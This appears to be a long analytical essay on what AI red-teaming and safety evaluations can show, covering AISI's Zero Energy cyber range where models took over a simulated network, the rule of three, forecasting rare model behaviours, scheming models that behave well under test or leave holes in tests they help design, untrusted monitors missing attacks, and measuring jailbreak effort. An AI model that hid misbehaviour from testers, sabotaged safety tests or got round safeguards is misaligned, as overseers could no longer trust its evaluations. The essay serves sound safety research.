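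The test came close to settling the narrow question. It broke a real generator, so nobody could blame the result on a flawed simulation. Owners also could not dismiss it as a fault in one product, because the weakness lay in how such machines connect to a grid. The result also gave people reason to expect longer outages from a successful attack on a grid. Operators can restart a generator that an attacker has switched off, perhaps within hours, but replacing a large one can take months.

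The Aurora test did not show that anyone could bring down a power grid. The engineers had chosen the generator and already had access to its controls, but an outside attacker would first have to gain that access at a real power company. The generator was also small. A single unit at a large power station can produce 1,000 megawatts, over 400 times as much, and grid operators plan to keep supplying power after suddenly losing any one such unit. To cause a long national blackout, attackers would have to reach many sites with different equipment and do the damage before operators disconnected the machines, whereas the test had no operators trying to save the generator.

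Aurora showed on real equipment that software could wreck a generator, an important step in the chain, but it added little new evidence about access, scale, intention or defence. Someone who had given that step a 50% chance should have roughly doubled their estimate for the whole chain. That is a substantial change from one broken machine, though the video probably persuaded many viewers of much more.

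### Zero Energy

Aurora's engineers assumed that attackers had already broken in, and tested the last part of the attack. AISI's newest cyber range tests an earlier part. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

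Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* says that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the NCSC helped to review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that automatically blocks suspicious activity. A model started on a machine connected to the network, without any login details, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. AISI gave the model only this goal, and the builders had not planted a route for it to find.

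GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth run short. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI, both models treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments to test them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

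GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve wins in twelve runs are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate on the range were 78%, it would win twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. But all twelve runs took place on the same network, so they show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy and are much weaker evidence of how many other networks it would beat. Runs on ten different networks would be better evidence of that than a hundred more runs on Zero Energy.

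The result was also unexpected. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Anyone who shared that expectation should have changed their beliefs substantially.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show the risk of testing with a stand-in for the model that will be deployed. OpenAI released Sol in July and began releasing GPT-6 Astra two months later, in September. A company that had tested its network with Sol instead of Astra would have seen every attempt fail and might have concluded that the network was safe. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts, so part of the gap between the models may come from elicitation. Whatever the cause of the gap, the test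 would have badly misled the company about Astra.

### What the caveats change

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its tests are therefore much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released product, which refuses many such requests. This matters less if the concern is a thief copying the model, or a future model that anyone can download and modify. AISI's work suggests that such open models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level during 2027.

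Some of the network's protections were also missing or out of date, which made the attack easier. AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Its small size could have made the attack easier or harder, since a larger network offers more ways in but is harder to search. The models had no internet access, which was probably a handicap.

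The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break through to. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as starting "from a position of assumped compromise". The runs therefore show what the models could do with a foothold inside the network, but not that they would have gained one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

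But the mistake is a little alarming in its own right. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI's review had not caught it. Specialists trying to build a secure network accidentally left a hole in it, and ordinary companies, which have less time and more machines, surely leave holes too. A test on a flawless network would have been cleaner but less realistic in this respect.

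The network had automatic protection but no staff, human or AI, who could notice the intruder and respond. AISI says the results therefore don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network. The median run took 15.4 hours, which is plenty of time for a good security team to respond but rather little for a team that works office hours. The goal was also narrow. Control of a research network could allow a damaging theft, but that would not be a catastrophe unless the research itself was dangerous.

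Other limits of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for the models' skill on this network. But the findings don't establish a minimum level of danger to a defended network, because defenders might have stopped every run.

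Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. But he warned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and that it gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also pointed out that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), he thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic government standards. He added that such attacks would probably be detectable.

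Haigh's argument from hard targets to easy ones is sound within its limits. Given a foothold in each, a model that beats a carefully defended network will probably beat a carelessly defended one. The claim is also about some share of networks, so it needs far less evidence than a claim about a particular power company.

### The earlier range

In April, AISI had been more tentative about the results from The Last Ones, a 32-step range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

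| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated company | Small, weakly defended | Small, well protected |
| Planted route to the goal | Yes | No |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Inside, by mistake |
| Automatic protection | No | Yes, with some features off |
| People responding to alarms | No | No |
| Results | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

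When the builders plant a route, they guarantee that a solution exists. A model that finds it has shown persistence and technical skill, but a real network might contain no complete route. Zero Energy removes most of the doubt about whether a route exists for one network, but the doubt about defenders is as large as it was in April.

It also affects how to read success rates. If failed tries had no consequences, a score of 3 in 10 would be nearly as worrying as 10 in 10, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 97% of the time. On a live network, a failed try may set off an alarm, and the defenders may close the route before the next one. Reliability matters much more there, and in that respect the perfect scores on Zero Energy are a bigger advance than the bare comparison of networks suggests.

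### When people keep trying

Even a chain that usually fails can become likely to succeed if enough people attempt it. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker has a 30% chance of taking over a power company's office network. From there, the attacker has a 20% chance of reaching the machinery, and, having reached it, a 10% chance of doing catastrophic damage before defenders intervene. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

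0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Each figure has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have succeeded, or the multiplication is wrong. If there are 500 attempts and each is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.006)^500 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

But attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the last step was given 10% because it is unclear whether anyone can do lasting damage to this kind of machinery through a network. The answer is the same for every attacker. If it can't be done, all 500 attempts fail. If it can, each attempt has a 6% chance, and at least one will almost certainly succeed. The overall chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 10% instead of 95%, although a single attempt still has the same 0.6% chance. If the 20% also reflects uncertainty shared by all attempts, the overall chance falls to about 2%. If all three probabilities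 do, it is 0.6%, however many people try.

Anyone who multiplies small probabilities to show that a catastrophe is unlikely has to say how many attempts there will be. Arguing that many attempts make a catastrophe nearly certain requires explaining why they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Attempts can also affect one another. Defenders who catch the first attacker may fix the vulnerability for everyone, while an attacker who succeeds may share the method.

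The example also indicates what a red team should test. If the red team proves that the model can always take over the office network, the 30% becomes 100% and a single attempt has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. But if the doubt about the machinery is shared by all attempts, the chance of a catastrophe over 500 attempts stays at about 10%, because with that many attempts someone would have taken over the office network anyway. Testing the shared doubt could move that chance to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. Aurora was such a test, because what it showed about generators was true for every attacker.

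### "Shown" and "cannot be ruled out"

Within a month, OpenAI went from making one of these claims about GPT-6 Astra to making the other. The top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, is called Critical. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new attacks from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal.

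In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, citing strong performance in preliminary evaluations. By itself, "cannot rule out" is a very weak claim, because it is true of anything that nobody has tested properly, and a developer could make it true by testing badly. It was more informative here because OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High. With Astra, OpenAI could no longer argue that its model was unable to do these things.

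By the release in September, OpenAI was making a positive claim, writing in its safety overview that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". It explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

The published scores support this unevenly. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. Irregular, an outside security company, tried the model on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. This is a large gain, and a model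 that succeeds on more than a third of hard targets is dangerous, but whether that amounts to "many" well-protected critical systems is a matter of judgement.

Zero Energy fits the other route to Critical much better. The models had only a high-level goal and found their own way to it, and AISI says that its results support OpenAI's rating. However, the target was simulated, and the models were accidentally given a foothold. These results also came three months after the September rating. Until then, outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI's judgement and on scores that fell short of a clear demonstration.

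Neither statement was a claim that a catastrophe would follow. Critical is a level of ability, so reaching it does not establish who would attempt an attack or whether anyone would stop it. OpenAI's safeguards are meant to affect both. In its September account of the safeguards, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

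If a catastrophe cannot be ruled out, a developer already has enough reason to strengthen safeguards, because a safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the system is safe. Telling the public that an attack is likely requires stronger evidence. By December, AISI had shown that GPT-6 Astra could take over one well-protected network from a foothold inside it. Nobody had publicly shown that it could do the same on a live network with a capable team monitoring it, but AISI's test could not rule that out.

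## When the red team finds nothing: what a clean result rules out

Ruling out a catastrophe has to rest on tests in which nothing went wrong. In the earlier example of a company testing its own servers, a clean result was strong evidence only because the team was assumed to find a flaw 90% of the time. When a failure is rare, the chance of finding it is easy to calculate and often close to zero.

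### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* trials in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For this chance to be 5%, *p* has to be about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests with *n* trials would have turned up at least one failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

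Drug researchers use the rule of three when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. If none of 1,500 patients has the side effect, as many as 1 in 500 future patients could still get it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulatory guidance now favours it. The article also warns that people may mistake the rule's upper limit for an estimate, which can make side effects that nobody has seen look more common than they are.

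An AI developer that runs 1,000 tests without a failure can claim a failure rate below 0.3%. Over a million uses, that still allows up to 3,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests.

Ruling out rare failures this way soon becomes impractical. To be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in a million uses on average, a developer needs three million clean trials. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the developer might want to keep the total chance of one over those million uses below 0.1%, the threshold Clymer and colleagues gave as an example. The same confidence would then require three billion clean trials.

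A clean result rules out more when the tests cover nearly every use. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a population report that they had none, far fewer people could have had an undiscovered one than if only 10% reply. A company that has a model do the same 200 maintenance jobs every month could test almost all of them, though not in every state its servers might be in.

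### Common faults and rare ones

A thousand clean tests are still strong evidence against common faults. The table shows how strongly a clean result favours a system that never fails over systems that fail at various rates.

| Failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests all come out clean | Bayes factor of the clean result | Average failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | about 23,000 | 10,000 |
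| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1.01 | 10 |

If the system fails once in 100,000 runs, the tests miss the fault 99% of the time, yet the chance of at least one failure over a million uses is above 99.99%. Someone who saw a 10% chance that such a fault existed should lower that to 9.9% after the clean result, which hardly justifies the testing.

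The Bayes factor is roughly e^(*pn*), where *pn* is the number of failures testers should expect to see if the fault exists. Here they should expect 0.01 failures, so they would probably see none whether or not the fault exists. To lower the estimated probability of the fault from 10% to 0.1%, a factor of 111 in the odds, they would need about 470,000 clean runs.

Failures this rare do occur. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in 2026, it found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all three about 98% of the time. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that people use these models so widely that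 events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent afterwards.

### Assumptions that real tests break

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions match deployment conditions, and that testers notice every failure. Red teams can rarely be sure of any of these.

Automated tools can generate thousands of attacks, which makes *n* look large, but many of the attacks may be rewordings of a few. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained copies of a small model on attacks that had worked. The copy trained on 7,132 attacks from one tool was easier to hijack than the copy trained on 4,282 from another, and the researchers attributed this partly to repetition in the larger collection. The comparison used only 40 tasks, though the same pattern appeared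 in three of the four set-ups.

Suppose 1,000 failed attacks use only 50 techniques, and each technique either works or doesn't, however the tool words it. The team has then in effect run 50 trials. Its upper limit is about 6%, twenty times the 0.3% it might report, and it applies to the share of techniques that work.

Deployment conditions differ from test conditions whenever the users, tasks or attackers differ, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The choice of test attacker alone can decide the result. In November 2026, AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* reported that the same monitor, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions, missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had prepared the attacks.

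If a team tried 100 attacks of the kind this monitor handles best, the monitor would catch all of them about 82% of the time. After a clean result, the team could use the rule of three to claim a miss rate of no more than 3%, even though a better-prepared attacker could get through 23% of the time. The 3% limit would be correct for the attacks the team used but far too low for the others. Running thousands more of the same attacks would make the team more confident without correcting that error.

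A clean result also depends on whether testers would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If testers notice only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. If they never notice a certain kind of failure, the test puts no limit on how often it happens. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that two of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach about the incidents had not detected the intrusion until Anthropic told them. AISI treats its counts of models cheating in tests as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

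### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three also ignores how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt leads to 999 refusals and one harmful answer, a single try will probably look clean, but the prompt has an "elicitation probability" of 0.1%. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure this probability for every prompt in a test, either by sampling many answers or by computing how likely the model is to give one particular answer.

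The worst prompt in a large collection is usually worse than the worst in a small one, and the researchers found that this growth follows a regular pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Then, for large *n*,

−log Q(n) ≈ k × n^(−c)

where *k* and *c* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten worst prompts in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives them some reason to expect a pattern like this.

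In an invented example, testers try 1,000 prompts. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the tenth-worst 1 in 10,000. Using base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 4 to 3 as *n* rises from 100 to 1,000, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log Q by three quarters. It is 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000, where the worst prompt would work roughly one time in 50. If the testers had tried each of their 1,000 prompts once, they would probably have seen no harmful answers.

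Developers can use the same curve to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer during a whole deployment. As with repeated attacks on a power company, that chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce a harmful answer.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they falsely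 reassure developers.

The average error, though, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of that size would make no practical difference, but a developer shouldn't put much weight on any single forecast.

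Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact answer, which takes little compute but leaves out all other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each prompt and looked for any useful instructions. Their predictions were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would work more than half the time.

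Jones and colleagues then tested forecasts of what a model might do on its own initiative. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model's role, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. But a developer needs a forecast when no system prompt in the test has made the model prefer the bad option, and in those cases the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a smaller advantage. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

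None of the simulated deployments was more than 1,000 times as large as the test. A developer that tests thousands of prompts and then serves billions a day would have to extrapolate much further. The method also assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test, while real attackers change their approach when one fails. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting the temperature further down. The comparison also shows how the method could fail, because many lakes in summer have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and the drop can't be predicted from readings taken above it.

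Later researchers found this weakness. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method tends to forecast too much risk, which is the safer mistake, but can forecast too little when the test set misses a rare type of input that often causes failures. The paper proposes training models to fail in a pattern that testers can forecast. This has reduced errors in a password game and a simple grid world, both very different from a deployed agent's tasks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes a similar approach, splitting the training tasks into a small set for making the forecast and a large one that stands in for deployment.

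In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues worked on reducing the computation needed to estimate the risk from each prompt, then used these estimates to forecast the risk from prompts they had set aside. They wrote 309 requests in 25 wordings each and randomly split the 7,725 prompts, using 30% to make the forecast and 70% to check it. Nearly every request in the second group therefore also appears in the first, in different words. The forecast's success is good evidence about new wordings of known requests, but much weaker evidence about new requests.

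Other researchers use importance sampling, which makes rare events more common in the test and then corrects for it. If testers produce a dangerous type of output 1,000 times as often as normal, they count each case as a thousandth of a case. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a tool that estimates the probability of a behaviour and maps the kinds of prompt that trigger the worst cases, without access to the model's internals. All these methods help with failures that testers can describe in advance, but much less with failures that nobody has thought of.

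### A model that hides

These methods also treat failures as accidents, but a scheming model would choose when to fail. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research calls a model scheming if it is badly misaligned and deliberately tries to undermine its developer's safety measures. In *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence*, he asks what developers can learn about such a model by searching hard, after training and before release, for inputs that make it do something very bad. He thinks this search could give them strong evidence that a model is scheming, but doubts it could give them very strong evidence that a model isn't.

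In Shlegeris's example, the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is a schemer. It wants a procedure that would block 95% of schemers and 10% of innocent models. An innocent model would then be 18 times as likely to pass as a schemer (90% versus 5%), a Bayes factor that Shlegeris rounds to about 20. The chance that the developer has a schemer and releases it would be 1%.

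A method that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever kind of model it is testing, would be impressive, but its Bayes factor would be only 90/10, or 9. Shlegeris thinks behavioural red-teaming might have a factor of about 2. If the chance that the model is a schemer starts at 20%, a clean result lowers it to 1.2% with a factor of 20, 2.7% with a factor of 9, and 11% with a factor of 2.

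A clean result can't lower the odds that the model is a schemer by a factor of more than one divided by the chance that a schemer would pass. So to get a factor of 20, the team has to be at least 95% sure that it would have caught a schemer. A team that would catch half of all schemers and never accuses an innocent model gets a factor of 2.

Shlegeris expects so little for several reasons. A capable schemer might behave well whenever it could be facing a test, or misbehave so rarely that the test would probably miss it. He thinks developers can test perhaps 0.1% as many inputs as the model will receive in use. That is 1,000 tests for every million uses, so the table above applies directly. Also, if the developer has already trained the model on inputs like those in the test, good behaviour on them is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

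Searching harder may not help, because a hard enough search will make almost any current model misbehave. Models that aren't scheming also make strange mistakes, and nobody knows how many to expect. A team could easily end up with many mildly suspicious outputs and no way to tell whether there are more than normal. Shlegeris expects such ambiguous results to be common, and he worries that a developer could then report whatever conclusion it wanted without clearly breaking its own policy.

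His factor of 2 is a personal judgement, and other people's judgements differ. Tom Davidson, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, expects more evidence of scheming to appear if models are scheming. He argues that if weak schemers behave well to avoid detection, developers can use their labour to build better tests for the next generation. To beat those tests on its first attempt, a later model would have to be much smarter than the earlier one that spent a long time designing them. This is a good argument if the earlier models do the work honestly, but a schemer might leave holes in the tests it designs, so people would need a way to check the design without relying on the schemer.

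Five independent tests with a factor of 2 each would give a combined factor of 32, which is more than Shlegeris's developer needs. But a model that can recognize one of them as a test can probably recognize the others.

Testers have an advantage in deployments where a model will have only a few chances to cause a catastrophe. The model can't pass up most of those chances, and the team can test many more situations than the model will ever meet. Shlegeris accepts this, but thinks the developer would often do better to guard those few occasions directly.

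### Testing during deployment

Some of these objections are weaker when the testing happens during the real deployment. Shlegeris himself proposes red-teaming throughout deployment for the untrusted monitor, an AI model that checks another model's work even though its developer can't rule out that it is scheming too. Testing during deployment lets testers draw on real work, so they have less need to invent a convincing imitation of it. The monitor also can't hide by failing rarely, because if it lets only one attack in 1,000 through, it still catches the other 999.

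Live use also increases *n*. If a company follows its 1,000 clean tests with a limited release of 30,000 uses, checks every one and finds no failure, the upper limit falls from 0.3% to about 0.01%, and nearly all the evidence comes from real tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest extending their forecasts similarly. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among real prompts as a measure of how close the model is to a failure, and use the trend to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

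A company can learn from failures in use only if it survives them, and nobody can measure the rate of catastrophes by waiting for one. The company has to count something earlier and less harmful, such as attempts that a safeguard stopped, and then argue separately about how far those attempts could have gone. It also has to detect attempts that nobody planted as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening. If that continues, a month of deployment with no detected attempts will be weaker evidence of safety than it is now.

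### One finding against a thousand clean runs

Suppose a red team would catch half of all schemers and wrongly accuse 1% of innocent models. An accusation then has a Bayes factor of 50 in favor of scheming, while a clean result has a factor of about 2 against it. If the chance of scheming was 20% before the test, an accusation raises it to 93%, and a clean result lowers it only to 11%.

The strength of a finding depends mostly on the rate of false alarms, while the strength of a clean result depends mostly on the rate of misses. Teams can identify false alarms by reading the logs for each finding and trying to reproduce it, but they can't check failures they didn't find. They can hide known faults in a system and count how many the testers catch, but that measures how well the testers find the sort of fault that somebody thought to hide.

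This asymmetry is greatest for questions about what a model can do, since a single success shows the ability. Questions about what a model would do are harder, because searching hard enough can produce bad behaviour that would never come up in use. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising prompts to trigger a behaviour can find examples too rare to matter and still miss others. If the team in the example accused 25% of innocent models instead of 1%, an accusation would raise the odds of guilt by a factor of only 2, and a clean result would lower them by a factor of 1.5.

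Findings are also easier to show to other people than clean results are. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that outsiders are unlikely to act on evidence that comes only from a model's internals, so a recorded act of sabotage may persuade them where a technical analysis would not. A clean result provides no such recording, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the team searched in the right places, however many runs it did.

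A developer can also turn a finding into a clean result without making the model safer. As Shlegeris points out, it could train the model on the alarming examples and then rerun the evaluation. If the training removed only the behavior in those examples, the model will pass whether or not the underlying fault remains, so the pass is no evidence either way (a Bayes factor of 1).

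## Turning red-team hours against misuse safeguards into an estimate of risk

A red team can imitate a person who wants forbidden help from an AI model much more easily than it can imitate a scheming model. It can open an account, as that person would, and try to get the same answers. It can also keep trying, and skilled teams have usually succeeded. In a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reported that every system tested had proved vulnerable. Another successful bypass therefore adds little information, so testers now measure how much effort a bypass takes.

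They care most about universal bypasses, which are single methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden request as fully as if it had no safeguards. A narrow bypass works only for particular requests, so someone who relies on one has to start again when the next request fails, instead of doing the work once.

According to Davies, the time needed to get past some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Davies attributes the increase to developers' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models, since scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort also depends on the subject. In one comparison, getting past the safeguards took 5 hours for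 biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Such figures are easy to misread because testers count different things. "Six hours" usually means the time that successful experts needed, whereas "3,000 hours without a universal bypass" is the total time spent by everyone who failed. An expert may do in an hour what would take a beginner weeks. Some testers instead report costs in dollars, which lets them include computing time but still doesn't specify who is spending the money.

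### From hours to expected harm

Safeguards that take seven hours to get around might deter a bored teenager but not someone who has planned an attack for months. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could work out whether its safeguards demand enough effort. The paper's hypothetical developer can't make an inability argument, because without safeguards its assistant would give real help with some large-scale harm. The developer instead argues that the safeguarded assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm a year. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

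Experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a person would want answered. Red teamers then try to get the answers, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). This gives a curve for each red teamer, showing how many requests they got answered over time.

Account bans complicate the measurement, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to search for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A separate red team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks to determine how large the penalty should be. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

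The next step, the uplift model, converts this curve into expected harm. Attackers have limited patience, and time they spend on the safeguards is time they can't spend on the attack. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the average damage from a success, f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The expected harm per year is

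R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

or the number of attempts times the damage times the average chance of success. The developer calculates this once for a world without its assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded one. The difference is the uplift, which is the model's output. (The paper prints the unrestricted assistant's success curve in its formula for the world without an assistant, but its definitions call for the curve without one.)

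To get the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, the developer starts from the unrestricted one and adds the delay that the red team measured:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

Here *Q* is the number of requests a day that an attacker would make to an unrestricted assistant, so *r* requests take r/Q days of work. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those *r* requests past the safeguards. After spending r/Q days on the work and E(r) on getting past the safeguards, the attacker has the same chance of success as someone who spent r/Q days working with an unrestricted assistant.

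Suppose experts expect 100 attempts a year, each of which would do $1 billion of damage if it succeeded. Attackers would make two requests a day, and the red team finds that it takes a day to get each request past the safeguards. Each day of useful work then requires two extra days to get past the safeguards, so an attacker who gives up after 90 days gets only as far as they would have in 30 days with an unrestricted assistant. Suppose also that 10 days of unrestricted help is too little for any chance of success.

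| Attackers give up after | Attempts a year | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unrestricted assistant | With the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 270 days | 10 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected damage a year | | $80 million | $920 million | $160 million |

The safeguarded assistant adds $80 million a year to the damage, compared with $840 million for the unrestricted one. A developer whose limit is $100 million can release the safeguarded assistant.

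Now suppose that anyone can find a universal bypass in six hours. E(r) is then six hours however many requests the attacker makes, which is a tiny fraction of an attempt that lasts weeks. The last column becomes almost the same as the one before it, and the uplift rises to nearly $840 million.

The red team measures only one of these inputs, E(r). Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without the assistant. They also estimate how much the unrestricted assistant would help, using tests of its capabilities, which can include laboratory trials with novices. Even measuring E(r) takes some judgement. For example, the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, count an answer as sufficient only if it covers a minimum number of topics on a list, and somebody has to write the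 list and choose the minimum.

If the experts in the example had expected 300 attempts a year instead of 100, the uplift would have been $240 million, and the same safeguards would have failed. Attempts at mass harm are rare and mostly secret, so it would be hard to show which number is right. But the safeguards remove about 90% of the unrestricted assistant's uplift in both cases, because the number of attempts and the damage cancel out of that ratio. Red-team hours are therefore better evidence of what share of the uplift a safeguard removes than of how much harm remains.

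Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose them so that errors overstate the risk. However, an overly cautious model that keeps predicting disasters would burden developers and lead people to ignore it.

### Safeguards that did not ship

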